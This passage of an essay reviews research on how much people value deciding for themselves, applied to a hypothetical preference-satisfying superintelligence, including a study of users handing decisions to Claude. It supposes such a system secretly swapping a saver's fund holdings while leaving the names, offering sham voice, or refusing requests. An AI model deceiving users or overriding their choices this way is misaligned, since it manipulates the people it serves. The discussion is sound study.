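The cantons with strong rights are also mostly German-speaking. Frey and Stutzer adjusted for each canton's main language, but they assumed it affects the contentment of citizens and foreigners equally. If something else about German-speaking Switzerland makes citizens more content but not the foreigners who live there, it would still look like a benefit of voting.

*Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) repeated the analysis with newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and controlled more carefully for language and religion. It found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language.

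Fischer's 2005 dissertation, *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*, which has a chapter based on an earlier version of this work, gives another reason for doubt. The survey from the 1990s deliberately included a disproportionate number of poor and elderly people. Researchers can correct for this by giving those groups less weight, as Frey and Stutzer did, or by dropping the surplus interviews. Fischer reports that the two methods can give quite different results.

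The newer data follow the same people from 2000 to 2002, which helps to separate the effect of a place from the temperament of its residents. But the cantons barely changed their rules in that time. Fischer calculates that the index moved in only four of the 26 cantons, and by more than a tenth of a point in only two. So we can learn very little from the data about what happens to people when their canton gives them more power.

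The most recent of these reanalyses, *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2012), used a 2006 survey of 5,565 people and a statistical method designed for individuals grouped within regions. Its twelve models included different combinations of cantonal factors, such as language, religion and public finances. Direct democracy had no substantial positive effect on life satisfaction in any of them.

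A canton's index of rights had a correlation of 0.82 with its share of German speakers, and with only 26 cantons it is very hard to separate their effects. The null result therefore doesn't rule out that the right to vote benefits people, but the Swiss data can't establish that it does.

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter did find that people were more satisfied with how democracy works in cantons that held more votes. Going from one vote a year to twelve, roughly the range among the cantons, raised satisfaction by 0.4 to 0.5 points on an eleven-point scale, and the result held in most of their checks. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that this made more sense to her than an effect on happiness, since politics plays a secondary role in most people's lives. A separate study, *Satisfaction With Democracy*, found no general link between direct votes and satisfaction with democracy, but found that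 direct votes narrow the gap in satisfaction between people whose side won the election and people whose side lost.

### Villages that voted

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local projects either at meetings or by direct vote. Researchers could not assign referendums to Swiss cantons in this way. A national programme funded the projects, such as roads and wells, and each village proposed one general project and one chosen by women. Normally, representatives made both choices at meetings that about 48 people attended, in villages with an average population of 2,200. In the villages that held a direct vote, an average of about 800 people voted, or 79% of those eligible.

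The villages that voted were chosen at random, so contented villages couldn't have selected themselves into voting. The general projects chosen were also similar, with roads and bridges making up 59% of choices in villages that voted and 61% in villages that held meetings. Still, people in the voting villages were much happier with the result. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme overall was 13 points higher. More people also said they would contribute their own labour to the project.

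The votes affected where projects went, generally favouring smaller and more central hamlets, so some people may have been happier because the project was nearer. When Olken controlled for this, the type of project, and whether it was the respondent's first choice, the votes' effect on overall satisfaction with the programme fell only from 0.10 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The women's project is another check, because only women could vote on it and only they became more satisfied with it.

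Olken's experiment gives better evidence than the Swiss findings that taking part can please people apart from the result. As he notes, the Swiss findings are hard to interpret because direct democracy also changes policy. But he asked villagers about the project and the programme before anything had been built. Their approval of the village head and the president didn't change, which suggests they weren't just answering every question more favourably, but also shows how narrow the effect was. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they were happier with their lives.

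It isn't clear that they enjoyed deciding, either. They also rated the choice as fairer, but a villager may be pleased with a fair procedure without wanting control over the outcome. One vote among 800 gave her very little control, and the village's choice wasn't final, because a forum of representatives from several villages decided which proposals to fund. It funded 12 of the 49 general projects.

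### Working for yourself

*Being Independent Is a Great Thing* (Benz and Frey, 2008) found that self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees who earned the same and worked the same hours. It used surveys that followed the same people in West Germany, Britain and Switzerland over several years. *The Value of Doing What You Like* (Benz and Frey, 2008), which covers 23 countries, attributes the difference to greater autonomy and more interesting work.

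Holding earnings and hours constant is meant to separate the procedure from its results, as the comparison with foreigners does in the Swiss study, but it removes only some of the results. A woman who leaves an accounting firm to open a bakery gains control over her day, but she also gets to bake. If she would have been just as happy baking for somebody else, her satisfaction has little to do with being the one who decides.

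Selection is also a problem, because people who hate taking orders are more likely to start a business. Comparing the self-employed with everyone else therefore can't show what self-employment would do for a contented employee. This matters less for a preference-satisfying system than for a government that wants everyone to be self-employed, since the system mostly needs to know whether control is good for the people who want it.

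Following people over time helps with selection but creates a timing problem. People often change jobs when they have become unhappy in the old one, and a new job is usually pleasant at first. If the baker was miserable in her last year as an accountant and delighted in her first year with the shop, comparing those two years will make self-employment look better than it is over a lifetime. In *Does Self-Employment Really Raise Job Satisfaction?*, Hanglberger and Merz (2015) accounted for this in German data by also looking at people who moved from one employer to another. This reduced the estimated effect of self-employment by two thirds, and they found no long-term effect specific to self-employment.

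The baker may still have been right to leave. She may go on preferring to run her own business long after the pleasure has worn off, and turn down a better-paid job to keep it. The entrepreneurs who accept lower earnings for years, cited earlier as evidence of a control premium, could be no happier at work than anyone else. In that case, the system would have to count a strong preference even though satisfying it does the person no measurable good.

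### Plants, films and visitors

Langer, whose lottery experiment made the illusion of control famous, also ran the best-known experiment on whether control is good for people. In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), Langer and Rodin studied 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents how much they could decide for themselves. He offered each of them a plant to choose and look after, and let them pick which night to see a film. On another floor, he told residents how much the staff wanted to do for them. Each resident got a plant, which the nurses watered, and the staff told them which night to see the film.

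Three weeks later, 93% of the people on the first floor had improved overall, compared with 21% on the second, according to ratings by residents, nurses and an interviewer. *Long-Term Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention* (Rodin and Langer, 1977) reported that after eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second.

The study became famous for the difference in deaths, but Rodin and Langer had miscalculated the statistical significance of that difference. In their 1978 correction, it falls short of the usual threshold. The groups were so small that three more deaths on the first floor would have made the rates 21% and 30%, an unremarkable gap.

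Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so in a sense they compared two floors, not 91 residents. A kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on one floor could produce a difference between the two groups. The residents who were given choices also heard an encouraging talk and had a plant to look after every day, which might do a lonely person good even if someone else had picked it.

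Schulz's *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976) separated some of these possibilities. About forty residents of a retirement home took part, and students visited about thirty of them over two months. Some residents decided when the visitor came and how long the visit lasted. Others had a similar schedule that they couldn't change, but the visitor told them when to expect the next visit. A third group got visits without warning, and a fourth got none.

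By the end, the residents who controlled their visits and those who only knew when the visits would happen were healthier and more cheerful than those who got surprise visits or none. Schulz found no difference between the first two groups. If knowing what is coming generally does people as much good as deciding it, a machine could provide much of the benefit by telling people its plans, without letting them change anything.

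*Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (Schulz and Hanusa, 1978) reports on the residents two to three and a half years after the visits. The health and enthusiasm for life of those who had benefited dropped sharply after the study ended, while the other two groups stayed about the same. People often cite this as evidence that giving someone control and then taking it away is worse than never giving it. The study doesn't quite show this, because the residents who had only known the schedule declined too, and they'd had no control to lose. All of the visited residents lost their visitors, but the two groups that declined may have come to rely on the visits more.

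With about ten people in each group, a few illnesses could explain much of the pattern. I still take it as a warning about experiments on dependent people. In the Connecticut home, residents could go on choosing and watering plants after the researchers left, which may be partly why their gains seemed to last. A system that let people make decisions for a trial period, then took away that control once it had seen how they chose, would be closer to what Schulz did.

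### Control at work and heart disease

Whitehall II is a long-running study of 10,308 British civil servants who were between 35 and 55 when it began in 1985. *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) followed them for about five years on average and examined how much say they had over their work, such as how to do it and when to take a break. People who reported little control in two surveys had 1.93 times the odds of newly reported heart disease, compared with people who reported a lot of control both times.

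Senior civil servants have more control at work and better health, but they also have more money and often had healthier childhoods. The link between control and health remained after the researchers adjusted for grade and for standard risks such as smoking. Low control also predicted heart disease when personnel managers rated the jobs, so the result doesn't depend only on gloomy people underrating their own control. Gloominess could still have affected the measure of heart disease, because part of it was chest pain that the civil servants reported themselves. Illness can also lead to low control, if someone in poor health misses promotions.

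*Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (Kivimäki et al., 2012) combined data on nearly 200,000 people from 13 European studies, including Whitehall II. It counted only first heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, which people can't over-report because they are in a pessimistic mood. People with job strain, meaning high demands and little control, had a 23% higher risk. The figure was 43% in studies that had already published results on the question and 16% in those that hadn't, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish striking findings. If the whole effect is causal, removing job strain would prevent about 3.4% of cases.

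So the effect is probably real but much smaller than the early Whitehall figure suggests. It is harder to say how much of it comes from lacking control, because the combined analysis counted only people who had both little control and high demands. A clerk with little control has to meet deadlines that other people set for their own purposes. A machine that arranged her day entirely for her benefit would give her no more control, and perhaps less, but it would presumably not set impossible deadlines.

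### Feeling free

The broadest evidence comes from surveys that ask people how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. *Happiness, Freedom and Control* (Verme, 2009) analysed the answers of more than 260,000 people in 84 countries. The answers predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did, both within and between countries.

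That is a very strong relationship, but the design does little to rule out the obvious alternative explanations. The same person answers both questions in the same interview, usually on similar ten-point scales, so someone who is in a good mood or never gives less than an eight will score high on both. Causation can also run the other way. Two men may make their decisions in the same way, but the one whose marriage and business are doing well may look back and feel that he steered his life, while the one who has lost both may feel that things merely happened to him.

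The question also measures the feeling of control, which a person can have without being in control. Suppose a system lets a saver choose her own funds because it has correctly predicted that she will pick the ones it would have chosen for her. She might rate both her freedom and her satisfaction at nine. Her neighbour, whose choices really are final, might rate both at six after losing money on one of them.

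## When do people prefer that someone else decides?

About one in six principals in the Zurich experiment would have given up money to be rid of the right to decide. But people who hand over a decision don't always dislike making it. If the saver values choosing at $1,500 a year, she will hand the choice to an adviser who can earn her $2,000 more, and she will be sorry to lose it. Her neighbour may hate choosing funds so much that she would hire an adviser whose returns are no better than her own. The neighbour's control premium is negative, so a system that made her choose would be acting against her preferences.

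### When control costs too much

In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) tested how quickly people give up the freedom to choose as it gets more expensive. In the study, 108 undergraduates drew cards worth $1 to $9 from four decks, under two imaginary managers. One manager let the students pick the deck and asked for their opinions. The other told them which deck to pick and, if they refused, said "Always do as I say."

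The students then imagined doing the task again and chose between pairs of job offers. Each offer came with one of the managers and a fixed payment, and the manager who let them choose always paid less. When the difference was $1, 64% of students took the offer with free choice. At $2, 36% did, and at $8, 7% did.

The offers fixed the payment, so students couldn't have expected to earn more by picking the cards themselves. This rules out overconfidence as an explanation, which complicates other experiments. But the managers also differed in their manners, and the students rated the controlling one as far less fair and less accepting of them. Some may have given up a dollar to avoid being treated badly, and might have accepted a polite manager who picked the cards. The offers were also hypothetical, so students lost no money by refusing the extra dollar.

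DeCaro and colleagues expected people to care less about choosing when they faced a loss. They had told the students that most people earned about $5, and they treated lower payments as losses. Students took the offer with free choice in 30% of the pairs below $5 and in 38% of the pairs above it. DeCaro and colleagues explain this by saying that a threatened loss draws people's attention to the money. A simpler explanation may also work, because $1 is a third of a $3 payment but only a seventh of a $7 payment. Someone who would give up a fixed share of her pay for the right to choose, as the Zurich results suggest people do, would keep the choice less often when payments were low, even if losses had no special effect on her.

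The experiment with coloured shapes also gives reason to doubt that the prospect of losing money makes people hand over decisions. Participants gave up at least as much to choose for themselves when they stood to lose money as when they stood to gain it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people delegate decisions with unwanted outcomes to avoid regret.

In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023), Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues measured how much better a computer's choices had to be before people preferred them to choosing for themselves. On each trial, participants could pick one of two images or let the computer pick. If they picked for themselves, the better image paid off 75% of the time. When the computer's image also paid off 75% of the time, the 36 participants chose for themselves on 68% of trials.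 That share fell to 49% when the computer's image paid off 85% of the time, and to 39% when it paid off 95% of the time.

On average, participants were indifferent when the computer's image was worth 17% more than their own best pick. The average premium in Zurich was almost exactly the same, but the methods are so different that the match may be a coincidence. Even when the computer's image paid off 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 participants chose for themselves on some trials.

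### Feeling able to decide

People want control more when they think they can use it well. DeCaro and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Miller in which people had to react quickly to prevent painful shocks. Those who thought they were fast enough kept control, and the others gave it to a faster partner. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* extends this idea to governments, employers and families, and argues that people who feel unable to protect their own interests will trade freedom of choice for economic security, even under a coercive leader. Most of this concerns the instrumental value of a decision right, because the faster partner prevents more shocks. It doesn't show that people who gave up control care less about deciding for its own sake.

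In *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, participants chose between a task that gave them more control and one that gave them less. Those who felt a bigger difference in control between the two were more likely to pick the high-control task when both paid the same, and more willing to give up money to play it. But the correlations were below 0.3, so most of the variation between people had other sources.

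Reducing people's actual control has less consistent effects. In another of their experiments, Munuera and colleagues had the computer sometimes swap the image a participant had picked for the other one. Even when it did so on 30% of trials, participants' preference for choosing fell by only about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, used a video game in which students charged a weapon by tapping a key as fast as they could. Some students could choose between two weapons, but both took about the same amount of tapping. They liked the weapons they chose no better than the ones the game assigned them, and were no more successful with them. People may enjoy choosing an image even when the choice does little, because clicking takes almost no effort,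 but in a tiring task they may want a choice that makes the work easier.

Some people avoid deciding because they fear making a mistake. In a separate experiment by Munuera and colleagues, the choices of 16 of the 58 participants best fitted a model in which people give extra weight to the worst possible outcome of choosing. These participants chose for themselves less often as the difference between the two images' chances of paying off grew, up to the point where one image always paid off and the other never did, even though they rarely or never picked the bad image when they did choose.

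### Decisions people dread

People who are competent to make a decision don't always want to make it. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wanted doctors he had never met to decide on his premature daughter's treatment. He thought he couldn't live with the guilt if something went wrong, even if he had been sure his choice was right.

DeCaro and colleagues cite a study by Beattie and others (1994) in which people imagined that there was only enough bone marrow to save one of two sick children. Most participants (82%) wanted biological compatibility to settle which child would die, rather than choosing themselves. Leaving it to biology wouldn't produce a better decision, so they must have wanted to avoid making it themselves.

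Botti and colleagues studied a real decision of this kind, whether to end a baby's life support in neonatal intensive care. Parents usually decide in the United States, while in France doctors decide and take the parents' consent for granted. The researchers analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit treatment. The decision and the outcome were the same in every case, but who had decided differed.

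The interviews came from a larger study of parents in French and American units, which Orfali and Gordon reported in *Autonomy Gone Awry*. They found that the French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with losing a child. Botti and colleagues found the same kind of difference among the 19 parents. They attribute it to parents feeling that they caused the death when they made the decision themselves, but not when the doctors made it.

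The two countries differed in other ways. French doctors gave parents less information, partly to protect them from uncertainty. American parents had less support because their medical teams changed more often. They also had less control than they thought, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when the baby was already dying.

Botti and colleagues therefore ran three laboratory studies in which students imagined being the parents and either made the decision or watched the doctors make it. In the last study, they described the decision as inevitable to make the students feel less responsible. In both the interviews and the laboratory studies, people felt worse when they had made the decision themselves. Students imagining a dying baby are a poor substitute for bereaved parents, but they didn't differ in their medical teams or in how much the doctors told them, so the interviews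 and the laboratory studies support each other.

The participants disliked making the decision but also resented losing the option to make it. A parent might want the doctors to decide and still be angry that nobody asked her. The model with a payoff x and a decider d can't represent this, because it only covers the parent deciding or the doctors deciding. It would need a third case, in which the parent could decide but leaves it to the doctors. She might prefer this to the other two, but it might also bring back some of the guilt, since a parent who could have overruled the doctors is partly responsible for not doing so.

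### When someone you trust chooses

In 1999 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published a study of Anglo American and Asian American children aged seven to nine. Some of the children chose what kind of word puzzle to solve, and others heard that the experimenter or their mother had chosen for them. Anglo American children did best, and went on playing longest, when they had chosen for themselves. Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen. They did not respond as well when they believed the experimenter had chosen, so they weren't simply more obedient.

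One interpretation is that a choice made for you by a family member who knows you and whom you trust can feel like your own. DeCaro and colleagues cite other research consistent with this. People in collectivist cultures often meet their need for autonomy by leaving choices to groups and authorities they accept, and Chinese employees find a manager who overrules them less coercive than American employees do.

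Iyengar and Lepper measured how hard the children worked, not whether they would rather have chosen. The Asian American children might have worked hard to please their mothers while wishing they had picked the puzzles themselves. The choice was also trivial, and we can infer little about any one child from a difference between group averages. Still, their study is a good reason not to assume that everyone wants what American students in laboratories want.

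It's hard to say whether a superintelligence would seem more like the mother or the experimenter. It might know a person better than her mother does, but she may not see it as family. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, Japanese participants were more reluctant to hand a decision to a program than to another person, so willingness to let other people decide may not extend to machines.

### Savers who preferred the median portfolio

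Many retirement plans let employees choose their own investments, but making a choice doesn't show that they want to choose. In *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, Benartzi and Thaler (2002) showed savers the range of results they could expect from the portfolio they had picked and from the median portfolio picked by their peers. Most preferred the median portfolio. The savers were employees of two organisations, according to Logue's (2003) digest summary of the paper. Benartzi and Thaler attribute the result partly to investors lacking well-defined preferences.

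A machine that learns what people want by watching what they do might see millions of people choosing their own funds and conclude that they like choosing, or at least that they like the funds. But many of them may have chosen only because the form had a box for it. To find out whether someone wants to choose, the machine would have to see what she does when leaving the choice to someone else is just as easy.

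The savers were comparing portfolios, not who should choose them, so the result doesn't show that they want to give up the choice. A saver might agree that the median portfolio is better and still want to make the switch personally.

### Handing decisions to an AI assistant

People have recently begun to ask AI assistants what to do about their personal lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to rate each conversation for signs that it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't reflect her values. They checked some of the ratings against human ones, and over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. That test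 isn't very demanding, because "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate".

Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of any one of these kinds. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These figures include conversations in which Claude merely endorsed a doubtful belief, so the share in which people handed over a decision is smaller.

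When people did hand over decisions and actions, Claude most often wrote a complete message or plan, which the user seemed to accept unchanged. Personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them.

People sometimes let someone else decide because it is convenient. Someone who asks for a polite way to turn down a wedding invitation may only want to save ten minutes. She has made the decision herself, or would happily make it if it took less effort. Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, found that effort matters even in trivial tasks. Students opened one set of boxes that they chose and another that a computer chose, and won identical points from both. When asked how they wanted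 to continue, 83% preferred to choose for themselves. That share fell substantially when they had to do an unrelated mental task at the same time. A busy person may similarly leave an assistant a decision she would have enjoyed making on a quiet day. A system could often help her by making the decision easier, for example by offering two drafts, without making it for her.

People also delegate because they trust someone else to decide better. Some users told Claude that it knew better than they did, and those who treated it as an authority most often gave it the role of an expert or mentor. Trust is a belief about results, so it can be wrong. If a system that satisfies preferences may discount a person's wish to choose because it rests on overconfidence, it should also discount a wish to delegate that rests on too much confidence in the system.

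In about 50 conversations, users regretted sending partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written or helped them write. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The count includes only regret that users expressed in the same conversation, so the real number is probably higher. But many of these messages had led to rejection or arguments, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves when things go badly. "It wasn't me" is better evidence that delegating was a mistake, because it is a complaint about who wrote the message rather than what happened next.

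In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the ones with moderate or severe risks were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, but ratings were well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values. A system that learned only from people's immediate reactions would infer that they like to hand decisions over. Sharma and colleagues think the favourable ratings may show the weakness of short-term feedback, but they allow that people may have "a robust human desire to defer". They also point out that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that the harm depends on whether it leads a person to act against her own values.

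These are conversations with one company's assistant, and the researchers couldn't track people across conversations. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It isn't clear whether people were relying on Claude more or whether different people were leaving ratings.

### Honouring a request not to decide

People differ in how much they want control, and the same person may want it in one area and not in another. A mother may insist on choosing her own investments but want doctors to decide about her child's life support. A superintelligence that satisfies preferences would therefore have to make decisions for people when they want it to, and doing so wouldn't override them. If it made the mother decide about life support because most people value autonomy, it would fail her just as it would by choosing her investments for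 her.

A superintelligence would have to understand what people are asking for. Someone who asks "what should I do?" may want advice, reassurance or a second opinion before making up her own mind. An assistant that treats every such question as a request to take over will make decisions that nobody asked it to make.

Sometimes the system will expect a person to regret handing over a decision, and it has to take that regret into account. It might then refuse to write a message for her, much as Russell's machine refuses to tie shoelaces. The refusal could be what she wants overall, but the system would still have overruled her choice about who decides.

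### Can she take the decision back?

A person who delegates a decision still decides who will make it. If a saver can dismiss her adviser whenever she likes, he chooses the funds only for as long as she wants him to. A system that gave decisions back on request, even when it expected the person to do much worse, would truly be deferring to that person about who decides.

Someone who delegates a decision gains less from being able to take it back if she can't tell when she should. A saver can compare her adviser's returns with those of other advisers. But she may have no way to judge a system that is far better at investing than anyone else, and ten years of leaving the choice to it may weaken her wish to choose. For some people, delegating is hardly a choice. A few of Claude's users said they couldn't think for themselves, and their reliance on Claude looks more like losing control than exercising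 it.

The saver has much more to lose by delegating if she can't take the decision back. Suppose an adviser would earn her $1,000 a year more than she would earn herself, and choosing is worth $600 a year to her, so delegating leaves her $400 a year better off. But there is an even chance that after the first year, choosing will be worth $1,500 a year to her for the next nine years. If she can take the decision back, she gains $400 in the first year and an average of $200 in each later year, or $2,200 over the ten years. If she can't, she gains $400 in the first year, then either gains $400 or loses $500 in every later year, with equal chances. That is an average loss of $50 in each later year, which leaves her on average $50 worse off over the ten years than if she had never delegated. She should delegate only if she can take the decision back, although both arrangements leave her $400 better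 off in the first year.

The experiments provide little evidence about permanent arrangements. DeCaro and colleagues note that participants gave up control only temporarily and only within the task, and they suspect that people would resist more if the loss were lasting or affected their civil liberties. They cite a study in which most people refused to give up their right to vote at any price, though a single vote almost never changes a result.

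Some people, however, want a handover to be final. A gambler may ask a casino to bar him for good because he knows he will want to come back. A parent who has asked the doctors to decide may not want them to check with her every morning, since every chance to overrule them would make the decision hers again. A system that tries to satisfy people's preferences would have to count this wish for finality too. If the gambler later begged to be let in, the system would have to weigh his earlier wish against his current one, and it would be deciding the matter instead of him.

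## Would a show of control, or a little of it, be enough?

A saver who insists on choosing her own funds gives up $1,000 a year. A system that served her might look for something cheaper than real control that would please her just as much. It could ask for her opinion after buying the funds, let her make small changes to its list, or leave her believing that she had chosen the funds when she hadn't. Researchers have tried something like each of these on people, and many were content.

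### Being heard too late

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether people value being heard when their opinion can no longer change the decision. They set 179 undergraduates a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was final, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Psychologists call the chance to give an opinion *voice*, and this result became the standard evidence for *non-instrumental voice*, the idea that people value being heard apart from any influence it gives them.

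It's less clear why the students who spoke after the decision liked being heard. Many psychologists think that an authority shows you respect by asking for your opinion. But the students may also have hoped to change the result. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, point out that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect it. If so, the students were pleased partly because of a false belief, as the lottery players Langer studied may have been when they picked their own tickets.

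Hildreth and colleagues tested how much having a voice raises people's hopes. They had 129 students list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win, while the others wrote about their home towns. Those who made their case were more confident of winning, by more than half a standard deviation, although only half the students could win no matter how many made a case. Yet in this experiment, students' confidence was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with how fair they thought the procedure was. From this and a second study, Hildreth and colleagues conclude that expecting to win explains only part of why people like having a voice.

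People may not even need to use the control they are given. *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought a procedure was, but speaking did not. The Swiss studies suggested something similar about the right to vote. This makes a right that has no effect tempting to anyone who wants to please people with little effort, because people who never speak up never learn whether anybody would have listened.

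These students rated fairness, though, and didn't decide anything. A person can think she had a fair hearing and still be willing to pay to make the decision herself.

### Two percentiles

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied something closer to deciding. Participants predicted real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and earned more money for more accurate forecasts. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

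In the first experiment, 32% of the participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts as they stood. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In the second, with 816 participants recruited online, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
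| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The three groups that could make adjustments did not differ significantly, so being allowed to adjust by just 2 percentiles brought nearly all the benefit. Participants didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. Those who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average.

An adjustment of two percentiles could cut a person's average error by two percentiles at most, which was worth about 4 cents under the payment rule. It seems unlikely that so many people changed their minds for 4 cents, so they probably valued having some say. But they may not have done that calculation. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people avoid algorithms partly because they can't tolerate errors they think are inevitable, and that they may mind these errors less if they can step in when a forecast looks wrong.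 Someone who expects to catch the worst errors this way has an instrumental reason to want the adjustment, even if she is wrong about how much it will help.

A third experiment asked how people felt after using the model. Those who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't, and they were about equally satisfied whether they could adjust by 10 percentiles or by any amount. When everyone then chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use it with no adjustments at all, compared with 12% of the others. A little control seems to have made people more willing to give up the rest. (The others had not made any forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had less evidence of how badly they would do.)

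In the experiments described earlier, people had to keep a decision or lose it entirely, so their control premiums don't measure what they would have paid to keep a fiftieth of it. In the model u(x, d), d is either 1 or 0, so it has no value for a saver who picks only some of her funds. Suppose the system lets her pick funds for $2,000 of her $100,000 and invests the rest itself. If her picks earn 4% and its picks earn 5%, choosing costs her $20 a year, compared with $1,000 if she picked everything. If she felt as the forecasters did, she might be nearly as content as if she had picked everything.

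But nobody regards predicting strangers' maths scores as her own decision. Someone who would let a program determine almost all of a forecast might not let it make almost all of her career decisions. Letting people adjust forecasts by five percentiles also raised the share willing to use another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%, which suggests that much of the effect concerns accepting advice in general. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that an adjustment of one percentile might be too small to satisfy people, and they didn't test professional forecasters.

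The control in these experiments was small but real. A participant who moved a forecast up by two percentiles got a forecast two percentiles higher.

### A card you didn't choose

Magicians can make people feel in control when their choice has no effect. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, distinguish two ways of forcing a card on a spectator. In a *choice force*, the magician influences which card she picks. For example, he may riffle through the deck while she picks a card in her mind, showing one card slightly longer than the others. In an experiment by Olson and colleagues that Pailhès and Kuhn describe, 98% of people picked that card, and they reported that their choice felt free. In an *outcome force*, she chooses freely but gets the same card whatever she chooses.

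Pailhès and Kuhn tested an outcome force called the Criss-Cross. The card the magician wants the spectator to take starts on top of the deck. She lifts off as many cards as she likes and puts them on the table, and the magician lays the rest of the deck across them. After distracting her for a moment, he lifts off the upper pile and tells her to take the card she cut to. She takes the top card of the lower pile, which is the card that started on top of the deck.

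Only 2 of the 30 people whose card was forced worked out that their cut had made no difference. Another 30 people also cut the deck, but the experimenter crossed the piles the other way round, so they really got the card they had cut to. Both groups felt about the same amount of control over which card they got. The forced group felt slightly less free when cutting, but the evidence for this was weak, and the experimenter may have unintentionally behaved differently with the two groups.

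Magicians told Pailhès and Kuhn that the trick depends mostly on the delay and the distraction, but a second experiment found that distraction played no part in its success. A third suggested that when spectators are asked whether their cut determined the card, they instead consider the easier question of whether they cut freely, which they did.

This mistake differs from the one Klusowski and colleagues looked for. A lottery player with an illusion of control is wrong about her chances, while the spectator is wrong about whether her action caused the result. The trick is also less impressive than it sounds. The cards were face down, so even people who got the card they had cut to couldn't have chosen which card it would be, and on average participants rated their control at only 47 out of 100.

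A better comparison for the saver is an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), which Pailhès and Kuhn also describe. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. These people did have a preference, but they mistook someone else's substitution for their own choice. A system could do the same to the saver by leaving the names of her funds on her statement and changing what the funds hold. That would be an override, as defined at the start, and she would probably defend the choice as hers.

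### When people notice

These tricks work only while people don't see through them. The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues identified what they called the *frustration effect* in a 1979 paper on unequal pay, *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*. Having a say usually made people more content with what they got. But when people given a say learned that someone else in their position thought the result was unfair, they were more dissatisfied than people given no say.

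The cardboard box experiment suggests one reason. If being heard makes people expect to win, losing disappoints them more. Another reason is that a sham hearing insults people by wasting their time and treating them as fools. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation about what they called pseudo voice, in which managers ask for opinions without meaning to consider them. Employees who thought their managers did this spoke up less, and those who spoke up less reported more conflict in their teams. Because this was a survey, the explanation may be that employees in unhappy teams were more suspicious of their managers.

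The frustration effect seems to be the exception. Lind and Tyler's 1988 book on procedural justice reviewed the research and concluded that voice usually helps and only occasionally backfires. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study, people who spoke after the decision was made were pleased, although their opinions changed nothing. One difference may be that nobody had promised them influence. If so, a system that said "I have already bought the funds, but tell me what you think" would cause less anger than one that pretended to wait for an answer.

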